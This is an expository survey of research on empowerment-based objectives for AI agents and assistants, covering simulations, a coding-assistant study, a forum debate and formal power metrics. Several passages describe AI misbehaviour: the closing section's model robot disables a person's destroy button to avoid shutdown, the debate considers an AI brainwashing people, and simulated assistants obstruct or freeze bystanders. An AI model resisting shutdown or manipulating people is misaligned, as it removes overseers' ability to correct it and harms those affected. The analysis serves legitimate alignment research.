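Even an agent whose only task is to explore can spend its time on the wrong options. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on, and the agent can change a digit while a random process picks the colour. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

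The agent gives up no knowledge by inspecting, because it already knows how the display works and could generate similar digits and colours itself. If it chooses play mode, it can never be sure that the alarm won't ring, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later.

An agent that maximises empowerment nevertheless chooses play mode. It controls the digit, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment whenever it can use the display. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, when it has no influence, so it averages half a bit per step. It would have no empowerment after inspection. The agent prefers play mode whether it maximises the long-run average or uses any discount factor between 0 and 1.

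Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers want. If they use empowerment to make an agent explore, the agent will instead keep pressing buttons whose effects it already understands.

Viteri and colleagues found that rewards for surprise lead to the same choice, since the agent can't predict the random colours however long it watches. A bonus for rarely seen observations also leads to it if the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps. In a separate example, an agent rewarded for the entropy of the states it visits chooses a state at random and stays there, although it could have learned something about its world by taking another action. Agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle also prefer noise, in the noisy room and elsewhere.

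Rewarding the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the alarm works better, because it then chooses inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Without discounting, inspection and play tie. An agent that watches forever will hear any alarm that rings, so its average uncertainty shrinks to zero in either mode and it earns the same total reward.

Some rewards for changing beliefs lead an agent to learn less than it could. In another of their examples, an agent can learn four yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total amount by which its probabilities for the 16 possible worlds change. Learning everything at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, which earns 1.875. Learning three facts one at a time earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers that option.

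Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain avoids this problem when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each one some probability. Their results describe the best policies for each reward in small, invented environments. They don't show how often an agent in training would find those policies or how often real environments contain such traps.

### Weighting options by relevance

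A designer could fix the count by giving some options more weight than others. Foster suggests giving each option a positive weight and scoring a menu by the sum of its options' weights. On the toggle board, we could give each room a weight of 1 and each course of events with the switches a much smaller weight.

The weight would have to be very small. With seven switches and three steps, the 512 courses of events outweigh the four rooms if each counts for more than 1/128 as much as a room. With 100 switches, there are about a million courses of events, and the limit falls to about four in a million. In a richer environment, designers would need to give irrelevant details no weight at all, so they would have to know which details are irrelevant.

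Individual power deals with this by scoring only the candidate goals on a list, so adding switches makes no difference. But designers have to write the list, and if they leave out a room that someone wants to enter, losing access to it doesn't lower the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that different lists give different scores, and that a robot with some control over the list could manipulate it to raise its score.

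Designers can choose a middle ground between naming one goal and counting every option. Foster describes a ranking based on all the preferences a person might turn out to have. One menu ranks at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. If there is only one possible preference, the ranking depends on the best option alone. If every preference is possible, one menu ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and more. The ranking then can't compare most pairs of menus, and Foster's method for ranking those pairs reduces to counting options.

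The useless switches matter more as designers allow for more goals, because somebody might want any particular arrangement of them. Ruling out goals reduces this problem but brings designers closer to specifying the goal themselves. They may still know enough to rule some goals out. For example, designers who have no idea which room a parcel should go to can be fairly sure that nobody wants a particular pattern of light switches.

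Asking people what they want doesn't fully settle how to weight their options, because people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Costella describes Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer until a new government bans medical education. He then comes to prefer farming. If we weight his options by his present preferences, the ban no longer seems to have reduced his freedom. Some economists and philosophers would instead use the preferences Bob could reasonably hold, but they disagree about what counts as reasonable.

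Costella argues that Bob's actual preferences are enough if we use them to judge whether an option helps him express what he cares about, even if he does so by rejecting it. Her proposal avoids a separate list of reasonable preferences, but an assistant that followed it would still need to know a lot about Bob. Sen calls the weighting of people's capabilities "inescapably evaluational". Designers who use option-based objectives to avoid specifying goals also have to make value judgments when they decide which options to count.

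## An assistant that maximises one person's options

Designers can build an assistant that maximises its user's options instead of its own. A robot that maximises its own options has a reason to hold on to a parcel, whereas this assistant has a reason to unlock doors and let the user choose between them. It might be useful without knowing what its user wants.

### From Asimov's laws to simulated kitchens

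In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots follow three laws, in order of priority: don't harm people or let them come to harm, obey people, and protect yourself. A real robot following them would need to know what counts as harm in every situation. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed using empowerment instead. Injury and death take away a person's options, so the robot protects its human partner by keeping the partner's empowerment high, and it protects itself by keeping its own empowerment high. Instead of obeying, it preserves the influence of the partner's actions on it. Locking the partner indoors would prevent many injuries but also reduce their empowerment, so the robot has a reason not to do it. They demonstrated the idea only in proof-of-principle scenarios.

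In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants with a reward for meeting aims that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, plus a weighted bonus for the person's empowerment. In one test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go.

Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, the inferring assistant succeeded in all 100 trials and the person took an average of 2.6 steps. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the correct goal was missing from the list, and in 50% when every cell was a candidate. When it failed, it had put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave it no further clues. The empowerment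 assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps.

They also recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It earned a reward for landing at the site but couldn't see where the site was. One version also earned a bonus for keeping the spacecraft in states from which random actions led to widely varying positions, a rough substitute for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% without the bonus. With the bonus, the copilot slowed and steadied the spacecraft, which made it easier to steer.

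When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues found a good weight by counting successful landings, so they had to know that players wanted to land.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to maximise the choice available to another agent, the leader. They measured choice in three ways: the number of states the leader could reach in n steps, the entropy of its state n steps later, and the entropy of its next action. A helper can estimate these by watching, without a simulator of the world. In one grid, the leader had to pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to hold the door open. Across three environments, helpers did about as well as agents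 trained on the leader's own reward, and sometimes better.

The helper's behaviour depended on how far ahead it looked. In another grid, the leader's reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel. A helper with a long horizon moved out of the way, but one with a short horizon blocked the tunnel because the leader would have few places to go once inside.

### Effective empowerment as help

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise a person's effective empowerment. This measure is based on actual behaviour, and Song and colleagues later applied it to language-model agents. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the person's latest action makes the future easier to predict.

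They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
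| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained with effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, but the other two trained assistants did little or no better than a random one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it followed its partner's lead even when a different pot was nearly full, waiting for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding another.

Myers and colleagues proved a theorem, which Song and colleagues later adapted, that gives some reason to expect such help. But the theorem concerns a person's average reward over all possible goals, so it doesn't guarantee that the person will do better at the goal they actually have.

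When a person has a single goal, an assistant can raise their effective empowerment while making them worse off. Suppose a person must choose between two rooms worth 3 and 0 to them, and chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. They pick the better room 95% of the time, so their effective empowerment over one step is 0.28 bits. An assistant that reduced the better room's value to 0 would raise this to 1 bit, because the person would then choose each room half the time. Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure based on the entropy of the next action has the same problem.

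Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when the goal limits what else they can do. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use assistants that suggest code as they type. A long suggestion may start well but then depart from what the programmer wants, so they have to find and fix the mistake. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer.

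Their method, Empower, takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the following text is, token by token. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability p satisfies

−log₂ p < η

With η = 0.32, p must be above 0.80. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40. The first three have a combined probability of 0.90, but the fourth lowers it to 0.36, so the suggestion stops after three tokens. With η = 4, p only has to be above 0.06, and the suggestion would continue past the fourth.

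This rule measures predictability, and Ellis and colleagues connect it to effective empowerment with an inequality:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

Every term also depends on the text so far. If the programmer's next token is easy to predict, typing it gives them little influence over the later text, so they lose little by leaving it to the assistant.

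The connection relies on several approximations. The programmer's own probabilities are unknown, so the method uses a language model's instead. It estimates entropy from a single sample, the text that actually followed. It also assumes programmers would accept any text they would have written themselves.

The inequality implies that a predictable token can't carry much influence, but not that an unpredictable one does. For example, the wording of a comment may be hard to guess yet have no effect on the rest of the program. A variable's name may be equally hard to guess and reappear on every page. That counts as influence even if the programmer doesn't care about the name, as with the useless switches on the toggle board. The training also doesn't measure whether the programmer ends up with more options.

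Ellis and colleagues first tested the method using the language model Gemma-3-27B as a simulated programmer. They trained the assistants on Gemma's attempts at 4,138 programming-contest problems, then gave Gemma 554 other problems. In each round, Gemma could accept or reject a suggestion and then write up to ten tokens of its own. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Gemma solved 17.6% of the problems with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative. The alternatives included the untrained model and versions trained to suggest 10 or 20 tokens at a time, so short suggestions alone don't explain the improvement.

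The advantage varied between models. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer and Qwen3-8B was the assistant, the success rate was 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% with the best alternative, a difference about as large as each figure's standard error.

A further measure took the programmer's effort into account. A wrong solution scored 0, and a correct one scored

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

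A correct solution that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 would score 0.86. With Gemma as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower averaged 0.150 and the best alternative averaged 0.057.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower (η = 4), and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would most enjoy using the Empower assistant in practice. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. When asked which assistant made more relevant suggestions, 61% chose Empower, but this was not statistically significant.

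The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and the other made 333. At those acceptance rates, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other, so they preferred Empower even though they used fewer of its suggestions. Its suggestions were also about half as long. Participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, which fits the aim of leaving decisions to them but doesn't show that they had more control over the program. The study didn't compare Empower with an untrained assistant that made equally few and short suggestions.

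### The case for empowerment as almost enough

These experiments treat empowerment as a useful guide when an assistant doesn't know a person's goal. In 2022 the AI researcher Jacob Cannell made a much stronger claim, that a very capable AI could be safe without a detailed model of human values if it simply empowered people. His argument has four steps:

1. In realistic environments, agents with almost any long-term goal will seek empowerment as a means to it.
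2. Advanced AI will therefore benefit from pursuing some workable approximation of empowerment.
3. Advanced AI will learn models of itself and of other agents.
4. A selfish AI and an altruistic AI therefore need to differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

Cannell adds that human values are complicated and change over time, so errors in an AI's model of them would grow as it planned further ahead. Empowerment would remain useful whatever people came to want. He argues that, for long-term goals, maximising a person's empowerment in the present is equivalent to pursuing their values.

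The first step is the claim of instrumental convergence. Tarsney's results limit how widely it applies, because which of two positions is more useful often depends on the person's goals.

One critic replied that the first three steps could be true and the fourth false. An AI that models people well still needs an objective that picks out the right people in its model and measures their empowerment correctly. Cannell agrees that this is a fundamental problem but says a selfish AI would also have to solve it to find itself in its own model. Even so, people would be harmed if an altruistic AI solved it badly.

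### Changing people and saving their power

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked how the formula would distinguish two plans. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to want power more, so they gather more resources for the rest of their life. Charlie Steiner, another critic, compared people's different values to rivers that all end in the same ocean. He argued that an AI that cared only about his power would want him to care only about power too.

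Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could make them wealthy more effectively by doing the work itself. This makes brainwashing less likely to be the best plan, but gives the AI no reason to avoid it if it would help. He also argued that the AI must preserve a person's identity, because otherwise it would be empowering someone else. Steiner answered that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything else it could. Cannell expects the AI would eventually want to change some aspects of people's minds, and thinks these changes would probably benefit them in the long run.

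The strength of the incentive depends on the measure. The original formula for empowerment considers every way a person could act, so their wants don't affect the score of their present situation. But their wants affect which situations they enter next, so an assistant that adds up their empowerment over time would score higher if they stopped wanting things that use up options. With effective empowerment, changing how a person behaves can also change the score immediately.

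A related objection is that the AI would want people to gather resources and never spend them. Cannell answers that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, money spent on an evening with friends may strengthen friendships that are useful later. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception, and suggests that the AI could use learned human values for short-term choices and empowerment for long-term ones. This would answer the objection, but the AI would then have to learn some of the values that empowerment was supposed to replace.

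The designers would also have to decide where the short term ends. A critic named Zhao pointed out that an AI with too short a horizon would be short-sighted, while one with too long a horizon would keep people saving. Cannell says the AI's discount rate could be tuned to match people's own, but warns that too much weight on the short term would weaken the convergence his argument depends on.

### When people choose fewer options

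People sometimes want to limit their own options. Zhao's examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. He also cites the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of letting players land.

Cannell sees the hovering as a problem of choosing the right settings, and notes that the game is very short. If fuel were limited and the pilot could live for years after landing, a far-sighted assistant would help them land, because landing would preserve more options than hovering. This resolves the spacecraft case, but not cases where a person's goal leaves them with fewer options even in the long run, as having a child might.

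He also says the submarine trip gives tourists knowledge and a good story to tell, so it may not reduce their empowerment overall. But they may want to go even if it does.

A harder case is a person who decides, after a very long and full life, to end it. Cannell expects the AI to prevent this and thinks it should, because most people who want to die would accept relief from suffering instead. His example is a happy man who would have wanted treatment before a brain tumour made him suicidal. Another commenter replies that several countries allow euthanasia. Cannell's example supports treating an illness that changes what someone wants, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when relief isn't possible or the person's decision is considered and stable.

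Byrnes objected more generally that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Cannell thinks many such desires evolved because they tended to increase empowerment. Even if that is how the desires arose, people can still care about fun when it gives them no power, so an AI that maximised their empowerment would aim for different things than they want for themselves.

### Getting the formula right

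Zhao also doubted that any simple formula would be safe to maximise. One commenter imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box, encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence over the universe but no way to steer it towards anything they wanted.

Cannell largely agrees that the details matter and describes his proposal as a rough sketch. He points out that if the formula measured only what an agent senses, a command in a text-based world that repeats whatever the agent types would give it high empowerment. He prefers to measure influence over the state of the world. Another difficulty is that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, although no one could work it out. A formula that considers every possible sequence would count this money as available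 to everyone.

He suggests counting only what a person could realistically work out and do. This might exclude the encryption box, since no one could plan through it, but the AI would then need an accurate model of what each person understands. Cannell expects advanced AI to solve such problems for its own use. A selfish AI that measured its own power badly would tend to lose power and might notice, but one that measured human power badly could score well while people lost control. Designers therefore couldn't count on the AI to notice and correct the second kind of error.

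### Disempowerment in real conversations

An assistant can also harm a person without removing any of their options. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. By values they mean deep guiding principles, not passing preferences.

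The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries of common patterns. One model filtered out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on scales from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

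A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm that a user is the target of a conspiracy, decide whether the user's partner is a bad person, or write romantic messages that the user sends word for word. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

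Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

The models also flagged signs that some distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some sent messages drafted by the assistant and then wrote that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because users may never notice the problem or return to mention it. The results come from one company's service, and the researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next.

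Counting a person's options would miss most of this. Sharma and colleagues write that their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities", and give the example of someone who wants to protect a forest and asks an AI to write a public comment for them. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values, even though they could still have written their own and the draft gave them an extra option. A false belief about a conspiracy also doesn't change what a person's actions could bring about, so their empowerment stays the same even when they act on that belief.

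Effective empowerment would detect some kinds of dependence. If a person always does what an assistant recommends, their effective empowerment is zero once we count the recommendation as part of the situation, because it fully predicts their actions. But someone who reliably acts on firm values of their own is just as predictable and would also score zero.

Situational empowerment has the opposite gap, since a prisoner who understands their position and acts on their values counts as empowered, however few options they have. An assistant judged only by this standard could take away many of a person's options without lowering its score, as long as the person understood what had happened and still acted on their values.

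Asking users what they like wouldn't reliably detect either problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when they had acted against their values, perhaps because many of those users expressed regret. The preference for Empower in the coding study is therefore weak evidence that it empowered people, although Sharma and colleagues found the least potential for harm in programming.

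## When several people share the same environment

The assistants described so far served one person, but an assistant can also affect people who never use it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for a single user, describes how an assistant may ask the user's colleagues for information, reuse what it learned from one person when it helps another, or detect other people through its sensors. Sharma and colleagues measured only how conversations affected the users themselves, and they leave the question of how users might disempower each other through AI to future work. The evidence on bystanders in this section therefore comes from simulations.

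### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, consider settings such as a hospital, where a robot might work for a nurse among patients and other staff. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds in which an assistant helps one person, the user, while a bystander pursues their own goal. The two people don't compete, since they can stand on the same goal square and neither one's reward depends on the other's.

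To define bystander disempowerment, let B(s) be the bystander's empowerment in state s, and add it up over a run with later values discounted:

J(π) = E[B(s₀) + γB(s₁) + γ²B(s₂) + …]

An assistant with policy π disempowers the bystander if J(π) is lower than the value of J for a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues prove that disempowerment must occur if

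ηδ > ε

The condition concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment over the rest of the run and lower the bystander's by at least δ. The number η is how much more often the assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant does, again with discounting. The number ε is the most empowerment that all other differences between the two assistants could restore to the bystander. If an assistant takes five extra trade-off actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.4 bits, and the other differences restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits. The theorem mostly just adds up these effects, and working out ε would usually mean simulating both assistants. But it ties the harm to the assistant's behavior, so two assistants in the same layout can have different effects.

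In the first version of the study, the researchers trained assistants on four hand-made grids with four option-based objectives, including those of Du and colleagues and of Franzmeyer and colleagues. In a grid with a hallway, all four objectives led the assistant to block the bystander's way with a box. For the revised version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

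| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant could move only the boxes beside it, the difference between the objectives was not statistically significant. When it could move any box, the empowerment assistant did clearly less harm than the assistant that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had many ways to help the user in this setting, so it was less likely to obstruct the bystander by accident. Unlike the other assistant, it also had a reason to open up parts of the grid unrelated to the user's present goal, because it was maximising the user's empowerment.

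The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. In one layout, the assistant that inferred the goal froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant estimated the user's options as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. The researchers didn't test these explanations. The drop from 31% to 27% is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the power to freeze people made the empowerment assistant safer. An assistant that estimated empowerment differently might well freeze bystanders, because unpredictable people nearby lower a person's empowerment.

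The researchers also looked closely at some of the layouts with the most disempowerment. An empowerment assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed that way, though it didn't do this in every training run.

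In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box that trapped them, but it left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Although the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, the study counts them as disempowered because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. A random assistant that can freeze people will also sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline in the last row of the table.

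These rates don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in a home or hospital. The program that generated the layouts hemmed the user in with boxes and kept other boxes off the bystander's path, which left room for the user to gain options and the bystander to lose them. The simulated people followed fixed route-planning rules, so they never learned to work around an assistant that kept obstructing them. The empowerment estimate covered only the next three steps and counted only the places where a person might end up.

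An assistant could instead maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders earned more reward than they did with the user-only assistant, but users earned significantly less. The researchers gave both people equal weight and point out that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of people grows.

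### Groups of agents that each seek options

Agents can also restrict each other when each one maximises its own empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, from April 2026, treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise. To calculate empowerment, the agents take turns finding the best way to spread a limited amount of effort over their possible actions, given the noise from the others. The calculation stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could raise its empowerment by changing only its own plan. Each agent then acts to increase its own empowerment.

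In one simulation, an elastic tendon connected the tips of two pendulums. A separate agent controlled each pendulum's motor and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held back the weaker one. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together, though each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated the other. Neither agent's objective included dominance or cooperation. The researchers then made one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. With this help, the other pendulum could stand upright even in some cases where its motor was too weak to manage it alone.

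The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to line up with their neighbours but could steer for themselves. Without an empowerment objective, the agents converged on one heading and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

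In a flock of 100 agents, the researchers chose a leader and made the others maximise the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock. The others lined up together, giving up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from them.

The choice of sensors matters here too. The paper contrasts its flock with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent maximised the number of different views it could reach. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction.

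### Counting the goals a person could attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase everyone's power, giving the most weight to those who have least. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised objective from explicit axioms, and the formulas here follow that version.

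The robot doesn't guess what anyone wants. It has a list of goals that each person might have, and a model of how the person would behave if they had each one. A goal is a set of states that would satisfy it. The person's goal-attainment capability C(g, s) is 1 if state s already satisfies goal g, and 0 if the world has ended in a state that doesn't. Otherwise,

C(g, s) = γE[C(g, s′)]

where s′ is the next state. C is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal, discounted for delay. If γ = 0.99 and the person is certain to attain a goal in ten steps, C is about 0.90.

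Individual power combines these numbers into one score:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

The sum covers all the goals on the list, and ζ is a number above 1. Suppose a person can attain any of k goals with certainty and no others. If we ignore delay, C is 1 for each of these goals, so the sum is k and the person's individual power is log₂ k bits. For example, four goals give 2 bits and eight give 3.

The exponent ζ rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which together have four possible outcomes, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both choices would score 1 bit.

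Seven axioms lead to this formula. Four of them make the score depend on a sum with one term per goal:

- Only the attainability of the goals matters, not which goals they are.
- Making any goal more attainable increases power, without sudden jumps.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.

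A further axiom requires that moving attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must grow faster than C. Another requires that delaying everything equally doesn't change how situations rank, so each term must be a power of C. The last axiom requires power to add up across independent parts of life, where the numbers of options multiply, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. For example, someone who can choose among four jobs and, separately, among eight homes has 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

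Heitzig and Potham prove that six conditions narrow C only to a broad family of formulas. They choose the simplest formula in that family and describe the choice as pragmatic.

### Favouring the less powerful

To compare situations that affect several people, the robot needs to combine their scores. The inequalities that link one person's attainment to their empowerment don't do this, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* presents them only as a starting point for the case with several people. Heitzig and Potham use the formula

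P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s))

where the sum covers all the people and ξ is above 0. A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, which lowers P. A person with enormous power adds almost nothing.

Suppose ξ = 1 and two people, Ann and Ben, have 1 bit each. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If Ann loses her last choice and falls to 0 bits, her term alone is 1, so P is below 0 no matter how much power Ben gains. Yang and colleagues' joint objective adds up people's empowerment, so it would rise despite Ann's loss if Ben gained more than 1 bit.

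This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If Ann, Ben and Cleo have 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If Ann falls to 0 bits while Ben and Cleo rise to 3 bits each, P increases to −0.32, so the robot would favour the change. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people who have 1 bit each can't make up for one person losing their last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last bit against gains to eight billion such people, ξ would have to be about 33.

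Under the axioms for P, people are interchangeable and P must rise when anyone gains power. Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, which rules out formulas in which the gains of the powerful can outweigh any loss. Heitzig and Potham's argument for the final formula also depends on accepting at least one of two further ethical assumptions: that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, or that some losses are too large for another person's gains to offset.

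The robot also has to consider the future, so it uses a long-term score:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ]

The sum runs over future times t. This γ is the robot's own discount factor, and η and ρ are positive numbers that penalise uneven power over time and uncertainty about the future. The axioms also allow formulas without these penalties, or with the opposite preferences. Heitzig and Potham chose these forms to give the robot the incentives they wanted.

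### Why the robot maximises softly

The robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))]

If one action scores 1 bit higher than another, the robot is twice as likely to choose it when β = 1, and 32 times as likely when β = 5. Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could push those aspects to extremes. But soft maximisation gives every action some probability, including disastrous ones. In a thought experiment where some switches would destroy the world, they note that the robot would sometimes flip one of those switches by mistake.

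They tested the approach in one small gridworld with one robot and one person. A locked door stood between the person and the green square the person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the person's goal, and its list of possible goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The test shows that the objective can produce useful help, but it included only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would share power among several people.

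### Taking orders and accepting correction

Most of the evidence about the robot's other incentives comes from calculations in tiny model worlds, usually with one person. One of these shows why the robot would follow orders. The robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two unlabelled buttons. If the robot plans to respond to the buttons but hasn't said how, the person can only guess and gets the task they want half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is then log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If the robot always does A, their power is 0 bits. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person has 1 bit. The robot therefore has a reason to explain what the buttons do and then obey them. Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version of this result for one fully rational person and a robot that can make binding promises.

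People also press the wrong button, so the robot may ask for confirmation. With a 10% error rate and γ = 0.99, a person's capability to get the task they want is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks them to confirm once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice, so it asks once. This assumes the robot considers only the person's present power. If it also takes their later power into account, it has a further reason to wait, because they can still change their mind until it acts.

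For the same reason, the robot would limit how many options it offers. A person who sometimes chooses badly makes more mistakes when there are more options. If β now measures how reliably the person chooses, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2.

The robot accepts correction only within limits. In another model, a person may have one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. Under most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. An agent that values its own options avoids shutdown in a similar way, but this robot protects itself for the sake of people's power.

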